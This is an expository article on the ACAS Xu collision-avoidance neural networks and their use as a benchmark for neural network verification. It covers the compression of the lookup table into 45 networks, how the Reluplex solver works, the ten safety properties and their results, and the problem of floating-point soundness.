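# The ACAS Xu networks as a shared benchmark for neural network verification

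## The collision-avoidance system and its 45 neural networks

The ACAS Xu networks are 45 small neural networks that reproduce part of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers built them to fit a very large table into a small computer. Since 2017, developers have used the networks as a common test for neural network verifiers, programs that try to prove that a network behaves as intended on every input in a given range. CAISAR's *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for users of one verification platform, calls the case a de facto benchmark and attributes this to its low dimensionality and well-defined meaning. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, also say that analysis of the system has prompted a significant body of research.

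ACAS Xu is part of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) family, whose version for airliners is ACAS Xa. The aircraft carrying the system is called the ownship, and the aircraft it must avoid is called the intruder. Once a second, the system uses sensor data to estimate the intruder's position and motion, then issues an advisory. The complete system can advise climbs and descents as well as turns, but the 45 networks deal only with turns. Their five advisories are clear of conflict (COC), which calls for no manoeuvre; weak left and weak right, which are turns at 1.5 degrees per second; and strong left and strong right, which are turns at 3 degrees per second.

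### A table computed in advance

Large airliners carry an older system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which the US Congress made compulsory after a collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people in 1986. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes its logic as a large collection of rules. TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines, estimates when and how closely the aircraft will pass, and selects a climb or descent on the assumption that the pilot responds after five seconds. Pilots do not always respond as assumed. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, one pilot followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS advisory to climb, and collided with an aircraft whose pilot was following TCAS.

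For ACAS X the designers gave up rules of this kind and treated an encounter as a Markov decision process. This is a model with states (here, the positions and velocities of the two aircraft), actions (the advisories), and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and the action taken. It also has costs. A near collision costs a great deal, an advisory costs a little, and reversing an earlier advisory costs something too. The best policy is the one with the lowest expected total, which satisfies the equation

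J(s) = minₐ [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · J(s′) ]

where J(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s onwards, c(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a, and the sum runs over every state s′ that might come next, each weighted by its probability.

Dynamic programming solves the equation backwards, starting from the moment of potential collision, where the costs are known. Suppose a near collision has a cost of 1,000 and an advisory has a cost of 10. If doing nothing leads to a near collision 5% of the time, its expected cost is 50. If advising a turn cuts the chance to 0.5%, its expected cost is 10 + 5 = 15. The turn has the lower expected cost, so 15 becomes the cost of that state in the calculation for the moment before. Repeating this step accounts for every possible trajectory without listing them individually.

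The result is a table of scores, one for each action in each state. The onboard computer only has to look up the scores for the current state and compare them. Kochenderfer and colleagues also considered the table practical because an authority can certify it and a manufacturer can load a new one without changing any code. Their table for vertical advisories took about ten minutes to compute and occupied roughly 300 MB.

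Turns need a bigger table, because the geometry has more dimensions. The horizontal logic of ACAS Xu uses seven state variables, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, the paper that first verified properties of the 45 networks, give in these units:

| Symbol | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance from ownship to intruder | feet |
| θ | angle to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | radians |
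| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | radians |
| v_own | speed of the ownship | feet per second |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | feet per second |
| τ | time until loss of vertical separation | seconds |
| a_prev | previous advisory | one of the five advisories |

Both angles are measured counterclockwise and range from −π to π. The first five variables describe the encounter as seen from above, and τ adds the vertical dimension. A large τ means that the aircraft will stay at safely different heights for some time. The previous advisory is included so that the system does not send an aircraft left one second and right the next without good reason.

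Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that dynamic programming produced a table with hundreds of gigabytes of scores. The designers then removed grid points wherever neighbouring scores varied smoothly, which shrank the table by a factor of 180 and left 120 million states. Each state has five scores, so the reduced table holds 600 million numbers, or 2.4 GB at four bytes each.

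A modern computer can easily store two gigabytes, but certifying new computer hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, so the designers wanted a system that could run on older equipment. That equipment had no formal storage limit, but Julian and colleagues estimated that anything under 120 MB would be acceptable.

### From one table to 45 networks

In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016), Julian, Lopez and colleagues tried two ways of shrinking the table. The first, origami compression, folds the table along its left-right symmetry and merges parts that are nearly identical. The most faithful folded version still took 812.6 MB. The smallest took 172.7 MB, which was still too large, and changed the preferred advisory in 11.6% of states. The second method was to train a neural network to imitate the table. The network took 2.4 MB, a thousandth of the original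 size, and changed the preferred advisory in about 2% of states.

A network of this type passes numbers through successive layers. Each unit in a hidden layer (one between input and output) computes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is the function max(0, x). A ReLU is called active when its input is positive and it returns that input unchanged, and inactive when its input is negative and it returns zero. The values in hidden layer i form the vector Vᵢ = ReLU(WᵢVᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ), where the matrix Wᵢ contains the weights and the vector Bᵢ contains the constants. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the outputs are close to the target values, which here were the table's scores at its grid points.

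An ordinary squared error keeps the network's scores accurate on average, but in many states the two best advisories have nearly equal scores, and a tiny error can swap their order. A loss designed for classification would preserve the choice of advisory but ignore the scores, which ACAS Xu also needs because its sensors are noisy and it averages scores over a weighted set of states that the aircraft might be in. The 2016 team therefore used an asymmetric squared error, with a heavier penalty when the network rated the table's best advisory too poorly or an inferior one too well. The extra weight on the best advisory was four times that on the others, since each state has one best advisory and four inferior ones. With this loss the network kept 90–94% of the table's turning advisories, compared with 72–74% with the ordinary squared error. Training ran for 1,200 passes through the data and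 took four days on four graphics processors.

This was still a single network, with seven inputs and about 600,000 parameters. In 2018, Julian and colleagues measured its running time at fifty times that of a table lookup. An encounter may involve up to 30 intruders, each with several sample states to evaluate, and the system has to finish all of this within a second on old hardware. Julian and colleagues tried deleting the least important connections, but they could remove at most 60% before the advisories changed seriously, which would not have saved enough time.

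Dividing the table did work. They fixed the previous advisory at each of its five values and τ at each of nine, and trained a separate small network for each of the 5 × 9 = 45 combinations. Only one network has to run for any given state, and the running time fell slightly below that of the table lookup. The networks' small size and five inputs, which later mattered most to verification, thus resulted from a speed requirement on legacy avionics.

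The versions that Katz and colleagues verified have five inputs (ρ, θ, ψ, v_own and v_int), six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each, and five outputs, one score for each advisory. Each network has 300 ReLUs and 13,305 parameters: 300 between the inputs and the first hidden layer, 2,550 for each of the five steps between hidden layers, and 255 for the outputs. The 45 networks together have just under 600,000 parameters, about as many as the single large network, and fit in less than 3 MB. The networks in the 2018 paper differ in having 45 units per layer and in treating the highest score, rather than the lowest, as the best.

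Each network has a label N(x,y). The index x is the position of the previous advisory in the list COC, weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right. The index y is the position of τ in the list 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds. N(1,1) applies when the previous advisory was COC and vertical separation is already lost, and N(2,3) applies when the previous advisory was weak left and vertical separation will be lost in five seconds.

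Katz and colleagues called the networks an early prototype, and the system has since developed without them. *The New ACAS Xu MOPS DO-386* (sUAS News, 2021) reported the system's first performance standard, DO-386. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes certified tables, not networks, as the logic used in operation. Its tables have ten values of τ, where the networks have nine, and together hold roughly 450 million states, compared with the earlier 120 million. Proofs about the 45 networks therefore apply to a compressed copy of an older table.

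### What a verifier has to settle

A property is a statement that every input in a given region yields an output satisfying a given condition. One of the ten that Katz and colleagues published concerns a distant and much slower intruder: if ρ is at least 55,947.691 feet, the ownship flies at 1,145 feet per second or more and the intruder at 60 or less, then the score of COC must be at most 1,500. (The odd-looking distance is simply 0.6 on the rescaled axis that the network uses, as CAISAR's version of the property shows.)

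To check a property, a verifier looks for an input that violates it. In this example, the query is whether any input in the region gives COC a score above 1,500. If such an input exists, the query is satisfiable (SAT) and the input is a counterexample. If none exists, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT) and the property holds.

A network with two ReLUs is small enough to work through by hand, and Katz and colleagues use one as their running example. Its input is x, its hidden units compute h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), and its output is y = h₁ + h₂. These equations make y the absolute value of x, although Katz and colleagues describe the output as always identical to the input, which is true only when x is not negative. Let x range from −1 to 2.

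The first property to check is that y is always at least 0.05. It holds at eleven evenly spaced test points, −1, −0.7, −0.4 and so on up to 2, where the smallest output is 0.1. But x = 0 gives y = 0, so the query is SAT. The tests missed the fault because the violating inputs fill only a thirtieth of the range. With five inputs, a faulty region that spans a thirtieth of each range fills one part in 24.3 million of the input space, and 1.5 million points chosen uniformly at random would have about a 6% chance of landing in it at least once. Earlier certification work on collision avoidance relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, though the comparison is rough because each encounter passes through many states. However many tests are run, infinitely many untested inputs remain between any two test points, and ruling out a fault there requires some knowledge of how the function behaves between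 them.

Bound propagation supplies such knowledge by computing, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each unit's value. Suppose the property to prove is that y never exceeds 2.5. For x between −1 and 2, h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 3. This range is correct but too wide to prove the property. It allows for h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1 at once, although h₁ reaches 2 only at x = 2 and h₂ reaches 1 only at x = −1. A verifier that stopped here would have to return "unknown".

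Input splitting gets further by cutting the input region into smaller boxes and computing the bounds afresh in each. Cut the range of x in the middle, at 0.5:

- For x from −1 to 0.5, h₁ is at most 0.5 and h₂ at most 1, so y is at most 1.5.
- For x from 0.5 to 2, h₂ is zero, so y is at most 2.

Both values are below 2.5, so the query is UNSAT. In the left-hand box, each ReLU could still be active or inactive. The proof works without settling which, because the bounds are tight enough over the smaller box.

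ReLU splitting divides the problem inside the network, treating the active and inactive cases of one ReLU as separate subproblems. In the active case of h₁, x is at least 0, which forces h₂ to be inactive, so y = x and cannot exceed 2. In the inactive case, x is at most 0 and h₁ is zero, so y = −x and cannot exceed 1. The query is again UNSAT, but this time the network is a linear formula in each case, and exact, efficient methods exist for such formulas.

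On an ACAS Xu network, input splitting can cut along at most five dimensions, though it may need a great many cuts along each. ReLU splitting has up to 300 ReLUs to choose from, and splitting on all of them would produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, a 91-digit number. Bound propagation helps here too, because a ReLU needs no split if the range of its input lies wholly above or wholly below zero.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it settles every query given enough time. Bound propagation alone is sound but incomplete, because it can return "unknown". ReLU splitting is complete when combined with an exact method for the linear cases, because there are finitely many of them. Input splitting with simple bounds is not guaranteed to settle every query, because it can keep halving boxes forever when a property holds with no margin. Soundness and completeness describe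 the algorithm as written. Katz and colleagues proved their method sound and complete, but they ran it in floating-point arithmetic for speed and acknowledged that rounding errors meant the program itself was not guaranteed to be sound.

They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. Running the network once is enough to check a proposed counterexample, but finding one is as hard as solving 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem asks for yes-or-no values that satisfy a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one of three conditions to hold, and no known method is fast in every case. The ReLU lets a network encode such a clause, because 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)) equals 1 if any of the three values is 1 and 0 if all of them are 0.

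## The ten properties and the first experiment on them

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and a particular network may be far easier to verify. Katz and colleagues wanted to know how hard the ACAS Xu networks were in practice, so they wrote ten properties and built a solver, Reluplex, to check them. They had already drawn an overhead map of a head-on encounter, with each point coloured by the advisory for an intruder at that position. They expected each region of the map to hold one consistent advisory, but they had drawn the map from sampled points alone. They set out to prove three kinds of property: the networks give no unnecessary turning advisories, the regions contain no stray advisories, and strong turns do not appear when τ is large.

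| No. | Plain meaning | Input region | Required output | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For a distant and much slower intruder, the score of COC stays below a threshold | ρ ≥ 55,947.691; v_own ≥ 1,145; v_int ≤ 60 | COC scores at most 1,500 | All 45 |
| 2 | For the same intruder, COC is never the worst advisory | As for property 1 | COC does not have the highest score | The 36 with x ≥ 2 |
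| 3 | If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network does not advise COC | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; v_own ≥ 980; v_int ≥ 960 | COC does not have the lowest score | All except N(1,7), N(1,8) and N(1,9) |
| 4 | If the intruder is straight ahead and flying away more slowly than the ownship, the network does not advise COC | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ = 0; v_own ≥ 1,000; 700 ≤ v_int ≤ 800 | COC does not have the lowest score | As for property 3 |
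| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises strong right | 250 ≤ ρ ≤ 400; 0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 400; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 400 | Strong right has the lowest score | N(1,1) |
| 6 | If the intruder is far enough away, the network advises COC | 12,000 ≤ ρ ≤ 62,000; 0.7 ≤ θ ≤ π or −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.7; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200 | COC has the lowest score | N(1,1) |
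| 7 | If vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760; −π ≤ θ ≤ π; −π ≤ ψ ≤ π; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200 | Neither strong left nor strong right has the lowest score | N(1,9) |
| 8 | If vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was weak left, the network advises COC or weak left again | 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760; −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π; −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1; 600 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200; 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200 | COC or weak left has the lowest score | N(2,9) |
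| 9 | A nearby intruder makes the network advise strong left, even after weak right | 2,000 ≤ ρ ≤ 7,000; −0.4 ≤ θ ≤ −0.14; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.01; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 150; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 150 | Strong left has the lowest score | N(3,3) |
| 10 | For a far-away intruder, the network advises COC | 36,000 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760; 0.7 ≤ θ ≤ π; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.01; 900 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200; 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200 | COC has the lowest score | N(4,5) |

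Distances are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. An input that a row omits may take any value in the network's range. The list amounts to 171 instances, all but six of which come from properties 1 to 4. Later researchers altered this set.

The three networks missing from properties 3 and 4 apply when the previous advisory was COC and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least 60 seconds. COC may well be the right advisory in those cases, which is presumably why Katz and colleagues left the networks out.

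### Property 3 as a solver receives it

The networks do not work in feet and radians. During training the developers rescaled every input, and a verifier has to use the rescaled values. CAISAR's tutorial gives them for property 3:

| Input | Range in the property | Range on the network's scale |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | 1,500 to 1,800 | −0.30353 to −0.29855 |
| θ | −0.06 to 0.06 | −0.00955 to 0.00955 |
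| ψ | 3.10 to π | 0.49338 to 0.5 |
| v_own | 980 to 1,200 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| v_int | 960 to 1,200 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

The rescaling divides each angle by 2π. For a speed, it subtracts the middle of the range and divides by the range's width, so an ownship speed of 980 becomes (980 − 650) / 1,100 = 0.3. The property sets no upper limits on ψ or the speeds, so the upper limits in the table for these inputs are those of the input range.

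Property 3 covers encounters in which the intruder is within about 3.5 degrees of dead ahead and flies almost straight at the ownship. The aircraft close at roughly 1,940 feet per second or more, so they would meet in less than a second. The property covers headings on only one side of exactly head-on. For example, it includes a ψ of 3.12 but not −3.12, which is equally close to head-on.

Write y with a subscript for the score of each advisory (WL for weak left, SR for strong right, and so on). The property requires COC to lose to at least one other advisory:

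y_COC > y_WL or y_COC > y_WR or y_COC > y_SL or y_COC > y_SR

The solver looks for a violation, so it receives the opposite. It gets the ten input inequalities from the table (two for each input), the equations of the network, and these four inequalities:

y_COC ≤ y_WL and y_COC ≤ y_WR and y_COC ≤ y_SL and y_COC ≤ y_SR

A SAT answer would mean that the network can advise COC with an intruder less than a second away.

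A tie for the lowest score counts as a violation in this version. CAISAR's tutorial writes the property in two ways that treat ties differently. The first, a list of alternatives joined by "or", uses "greater than or equal to", so a tie satisfies the property. The second, in the finished file, defines a condition for "COC is lowest" and negates it, which makes a tie a violation. An exact tie is unlikely to matter in flight, but two encodings of the same English sentence can easily differ in this way.

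Negating property 3 turns its "or" into "and", which suits Reluplex because its basic procedure checks whether a set of conditions can all hold together. Negating properties 5, 6, 9 and 10 produces an "or" instead. Each of these properties requires one named advisory to have the lowest score, so it is violated by any input at which one of the other four scores lower, and the solver must rule out all four alternatives.

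### How Reluplex works

If a network had no ReLUs, the query would contain only linear equations and inequalities, and the simplex algorithm, a standard method for such problems, would solve it efficiently. Simplex gives each variable a value, which may temporarily fall outside the variable's bounds, and corrects these violations one at a time.

The algorithm divides the variables into basic and non-basic ones, and the equations express each basic variable in terms of the non-basic ones. It can change a non-basic variable directly, and the basic variables then follow from the equations. To change a basic variable, it first performs a pivot, which rewrites the equations so that the variable swaps roles with a non-basic one. If a variable is out of bounds and no other variable has room to move in the direction that would help, the problem has no solution.

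Reluplex, short for "ReLU with simplex", treats ReLUs in the same tolerant way. It represents each ReLU by a pair of variables: b, the weighted sum that enters the ReLU, and f, the value that the ReLU passes on. The linear equations connect b to the previous layer and f to the next, but they do not connect b to f. The solver can therefore let f differ from max(0, b) for a while, and repair the pair later. Katz and colleagues used the following procedure:

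1. Set every variable to zero.
2. Bring all variables within their bounds, using ordinary simplex steps.
3. Find a ReLU whose pair does not match. Either set f to max(0, b) or set b to the value of f, with a pivot first if both variables are basic.
4. Go back to step 2, because the repair may have pushed other variables out of bounds.
5. If the same ReLU has needed five such repairs or pivots, split on it: solve one subproblem in which b is at least 0 and another in which b is at most 0.

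The solver returns SAT as soon as all bounds and all ReLU constraints are satisfied at the same time, and UNSAT when every subproblem has failed. Katz and colleagues chose the limit of five repairs by trial. Without a limit, the solver could keep repairing the same ReLUs forever.

They demonstrate the procedure on the two-ReLU network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), asking whether an x between 0 and 1 can give a y between 0.5 and 1. The equations are b₁ = x, b₂ = −x and y = f₁ + f₂, where each b is the input to a ReLU and each f is its output. For each equation, the solver adds a variable equal to the difference between the two sides and requires it to be zero, so it can handle a violated equation like any other variable that is out of bounds.

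| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | Remaining fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y ≠ f₁ + f₂ |
| Pivot and raise f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ ≠ max(0, b₁) |
| Raise b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₁ ≠ x |
| Pivot and raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₂ ≠ −x |
| Pivot and lower b₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | None |

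The solver returns SAT, with x = 0.5, without splitting on either ReLU. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (Kuper, Katz and colleagues, 2018) calls this approach lazy. A general-purpose solver treats each ReLU as an either-or condition and may work through the combinations, whereas Reluplex postpones these choices and can often avoid them.

Repairs alone cannot prove that no violating input exists, so the solver also relies heavily on bound tightening, a form of bound propagation that uses the solver's current equations during the search. Once the lower bound on b is at least zero, the solver can replace that ReLU with the equation f = b, and the tighter bound on b may then tighten others.

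Simplex programs usually tighten variable bounds sparingly, because it takes time. Katz and colleagues found it worthwhile to tighten the bounds of one variable after every pivot and make a more thorough pass every few thousand pivots. Often, once the solver had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the tightened bounds settled the rest. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so this corresponds to a search about 30 splits deep.

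Tightening can also produce a contradiction, where a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound. The current subproblem then has no solution, and the solver backs out of it. Sometimes the solver can undo several splits at once. If it is eight splits deep and the contradiction follows from the fifth, the last three did not contribute, and the solver can undo them all without trying their other halves.

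### The comparison with existing solvers

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with five existing programs. Four of them, CVC4, Z3, Yices and MathSat, are SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which determine whether logical formulas containing arithmetic can be satisfied. The fifth, Gurobi, solves linear programs and can also handle yes-or-no variables. Each program had four hours for each of eight simple queries on two arbitrarily chosen ACAS Xu networks. For each query, the program had to determine whether one particular output could reach a given constant, and in all eight cases it could.

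| Solver | Queries solved | Time for each solved query (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Z3 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Yices | 2 of 8 | 1; 37 |
| MathSat | 2 of 8 | 2,040; 9,780 |
| Gurobi | 3 of 8 | 1; 1; 1 |
| Reluplex | 8 of 8 | 8; 2; 7; 7; 93; 4; 7; 9 |

Gurobi outperformed Reluplex on the first three queries. According to its logs, Gurobi was quick whenever it could avoid splitting into cases and timed out whenever it could not. This supports the idea behind Reluplex, since the two programs differ most in how they handle the splits.

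The comparison is less informative about how large Reluplex's advantage was. Katz and colleagues attributed the SMT solvers' poor results to their lack of direct support for ReLUs and their use of exact fractions. Reluplex used floating-point numbers, which Katz and colleagues describe as usually at least ten times faster. Some of its lead over the SMT solvers therefore came from giving up a guarantee that they provide, and the experiment does not separate this from the gain due to lazy splitting.

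Gurobi's performance also depended on how its rivals' developers had encoded the problem. They gave each ReLU two yes-or-no variables, on and off, exactly one of which equals 1, and used inequalities such as f ≤ M · on and b − f ≤ M · off, where M is a very large constant. The inequalities force f to be 0 and b to be at most 0 when on is 0, and force f to equal b when off is 0. This encoding is correct, but solvers like Gurobi normally start by letting yes-or-no variables take fractional values. If on and off are both one half and M is very large, b and f are almost unrelated, so the early calculations do little to narrow the search. A smaller M for each ReLU, based on the range of its input, would have made the test fairer to Gurobi.

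Finally, all eight queries had a solution, so they tested how quickly a program could find one suitable input, which random sampling might also have found. They did not test how well a program could prove that no such input existed. The evidence on proofs comes from the main experiment, where Reluplex was the only program tested.

### Results on the ten properties

In the table below, depth is the largest number of nested splits, averaged over the networks in the row. The times per network are the totals divided by the number of networks.

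| Property | Result | Total time (s) | Time per network (s) | Total splits | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | UNSAT on 41 | 394,517 | 9,622 | 1,522,384 | 47 |
| 1 | Timeout on 4 | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | UNSAT on 1 | 463 | 463 | 88,388 | 55 |
| 2 | SAT on 35 | 82,419 | 2,355 | 284,515 | 44 |
| 3 | UNSAT on 42 | 28,156 | 670 | 52,080 | 22 |
| 4 | UNSAT on 42 | 12,475 | 297 | 23,940 | 21 |
| 5 | UNSAT | 19,355 | 19,355 | 58,914 | 46 |
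| 6 | UNSAT | 180,288 | 180,288 | 548,496 | 50 |
| 7 | Timeout | – | – | – | – |
| 8 | SAT | 40,102 | 40,102 | 116,697 | 69 |
| 9 | UNSAT | 99,634 | 99,634 | 227,002 | 48 |
| 10 | UNSAT | 19,944 | 19,944 | 88,520 | 49 |

Reluplex settled 166 of the 171 instances, proving the property in 130 and finding a counterexample in 36. The settled instances took just over ten days of computing in total. Property 6 took 50 hours, so the four-hour limit from the solver comparison cannot have applied here.

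A proof of property 1 took about 37,000 splits on average, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ combinations that 300 ReLUs allow, and the search never came close to a depth of 300. Bound tightening and conflict analysis evidently removed nearly all of the theoretical search space.

The count of 130 proofs understates how hard the task was. Properties 3 and 4 account for 84 of the proofs but less than 5% of the time, at about 11 minutes and 5 minutes per network. A proof of property 1 took 2 hours and 40 minutes on average, excluding the four networks on which the solver ran out of time. Wide input regions are generally harder to verify, and property 1 lets both angles take any value, while properties 3 and 4 restrict the inputs to a small box.

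Size explains only part of the difference in running time. The regions of properties 3 and 9 are nearly equal by volume, at about one part in 40 million and one part in 32 million of the full input range, but property 9 took almost 150 times as long as property 3 on an average network. The four alternatives in property 9's negation may explain some of that gap, but hardly all of it.

For the single network that satisfied property 2, Katz and colleagues report 88,388 splits in 463 seconds, or about 190 a second. Every other row in the results gives between two and five splits a second. Either the split count or the time may be a misprint, so it would be unwise to draw conclusions from that row.

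Property 2 also failed most often, holding on only one of its 36 networks, yet Katz and colleagues concluded that the behaviour was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, and property 2 concerns only networks whose previous advisory was a turn, so they may go on advising a turn even when the intruder is far away. This explains why COC does not rank first, but it does not fully explain why COC ranks last, behind even a strong turn in the opposite direction, as it does in every violation of property 2. Whether or not the behaviour is acceptable, the 35 counterexamples revealed behaviour that the people who wrote the property had not expected. They also show that a formal property can be wrong about what counts as good behaviour, which a solver cannot detect.

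Checking property 8 revealed a clearer fault. The property requires N(2,9) to advise either weak left or COC when the previous advisory was weak left and vertical separation is assured for 100 seconds. After 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network advised something else and disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy. Katz and colleagues said that retraining the network would deal with it.

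Property 7 remained unresolved because its check timed out. The property covers the entire input range of N(1,9), and Katz and colleagues attributed the timeout to this large region and to the particular network.

The developers of Reluplex designed this test. Two of them, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, had also worked on compressing the lookup table into networks, and their knowledge of the system is a reason to think the properties describe sensible behaviour. But nobody outside the team chose the instances, and no other solver attempted the full set.

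Such a test can show that the task was possible. Earlier dedicated tools had managed networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units, and Reluplex settled most of its queries on networks with 300 units. A few successful runs are enough to support that claim, whoever performs them, and Katz and colleagues put their code and experiments online so that others could repeat the runs. The runs don't show how Reluplex would perform on networks of a different shape. Kuper and colleagues report that dividing the system into many small networks made each one easier to verify. In their initial experiments, the solver generally found networks with many narrow layers easier than networks with a few wide ones. The ACAS Xu networks, with six hidden layers of 50 units each, were therefore a fairly favourable case.

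### Robustness around single points

The ten properties describe what a network should do in a named kind of encounter. Katz and colleagues also tested adversarial robustness, which requires no such description. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, define it as a proof that small changes to a correctly classified input cannot cause the network to misclassify it. For ACAS Xu the condition is that the same advisory keeps the lowest score at every input x′ within a distance δ of a chosen input x:

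‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ

The symbol on the left is the largest difference in any single input, so the region is a box centred on x with sides of length 2δ. Katz and colleagues tested one network at five arbitrary points with five values of δ. Each cell gives the result and the time in seconds.

| Point | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.075 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.025 | δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SAT, 135 | SAT, 239 | SAT, 24 | UNSAT, 609 | UNSAT, 57 |
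| 2 | UNSAT, 5,880 | UNSAT, 1,167 | UNSAT, 285 | UNSAT, 57 | UNSAT, 5 |
| 3 | UNSAT, 863 | UNSAT, 436 | UNSAT, 99 | UNSAT, 53 | UNSAT, 1 |
| 4 | SAT, 2 | SAT, 977 | SAT, 1,168 | UNSAT, 656 | UNSAT, 7 |
| 5 | UNSAT, 14,560 | UNSAT, 4,344 | UNSAT, 1,331 | UNSAT, 221 | UNSAT, 6 |

At points 2, 3 and 5 the advisory stays the same throughout the largest box. At points 1 and 4 it changes somewhere between δ = 0.025 and δ = 0.05, and further queries could repeatedly halve that interval.

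A SAT result here may reflect a correct change of advisory rather than a fault. Using one δ for both distances and angles makes sense only on the network's rescaled inputs, where 0.05 corresponds to about 3,000 feet and 18 degrees. An intruder that much closer and on a different bearing may well require a different advisory. Any correct network has boundaries between advisories, and a point near one will fail the test if δ is large enough. Katz and colleagues therefore expected engineers to set an acceptable δ for each point.

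Checking time can grow much faster than the width of the input box. At point 5, a box ten times as wide took more than 2,400 times as long to check. The ratio was about 1,200 at point 2 and 860 at point 3. Every column uses the same network, so the growth comes entirely from the input region.

Katz and colleagues also defined a global version of robustness, which covers all inputs. It uses two copies of the network, each with its own input, and requires that whenever the inputs differ by at most δ, no score differs by more than ε. For an ACAS Xu network, this would double the number of ReLUs to 600, and the search would not be confined to a small box of inputs. Katz and colleagues managed to prove global robustness only for small networks.

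### Rounding errors

The UNSAT results depend on the arithmetic of the program that produced them. A large query can take millions of pivots, each of which multiplies and divides many numbers. The numerators and denominators of exact fractions can become very long in the process, so Katz and colleagues used double-precision floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result to about 16 significant digits.

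They took several precautions against a build-up of error. The program avoided pivots that required division by extremely small numbers. After every 5,000 pivots, it substituted the variables' current values into the original equations and added up the discrepancies. If the sum exceeded 10⁻⁶, it went back to the original equations and repeated only the pivots needed to reach the current arrangement of basic and non-basic variables. This usually took far fewer pivots than the search had, so less error built up. Most experiments needed at most two such restorations.

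Katz and colleagues wrote that restoring the equations increased their confidence but "does not guarantee soundness". The check compares the variables' current values with the original equations, but an UNSAT result also depends on bounds the solver has derived. If rounding makes one of those bounds too tight, it can exclude a real counterexample and lead the solver to report a false property as proved.

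Anyone can check the 36 counterexamples to the ten properties without relying on the solver, by running the network on each input and looking at the scores. The 130 proofs can't be checked this way, so Katz and colleagues proposed replaying the floating-point solution in exact arithmetic, or having the solver write out a proof that a separate program could verify. In 2017 they left both for future work.

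## How other researchers took up the networks

Katz and colleagues released their networks and code in 2017, and within three years several other groups had tried their own programs on the networks. Earlier test networks had attracted much less interest.

### Test networks before ACAS Xu

Researchers had verified neural networks before Reluplex. In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017), Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues write that, as far as they know, Zakrzewski proposed the first method in 2001, for networks with one hidden layer. Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella followed in 2010 and 2012. According to Katz and colleagues, their networks had at most 20 hidden units and used the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, instead of the ReLU. Pulina and Tacchella replaced each curve with straight pieces and gave the result to an SMT solver. Whenever the solver returned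 a counterexample that did not hold for the real network, they made the approximation finer and tried again.

There is little sign that anyone else adopted these networks. In *DNNV*, Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer gathered 19 sets of test problems in 2021 from publications on 13 verifiers, and these networks are not among them. The sigmoid may have been an obstacle, because Reluplex and many of its successors accept only piecewise-linear functions.

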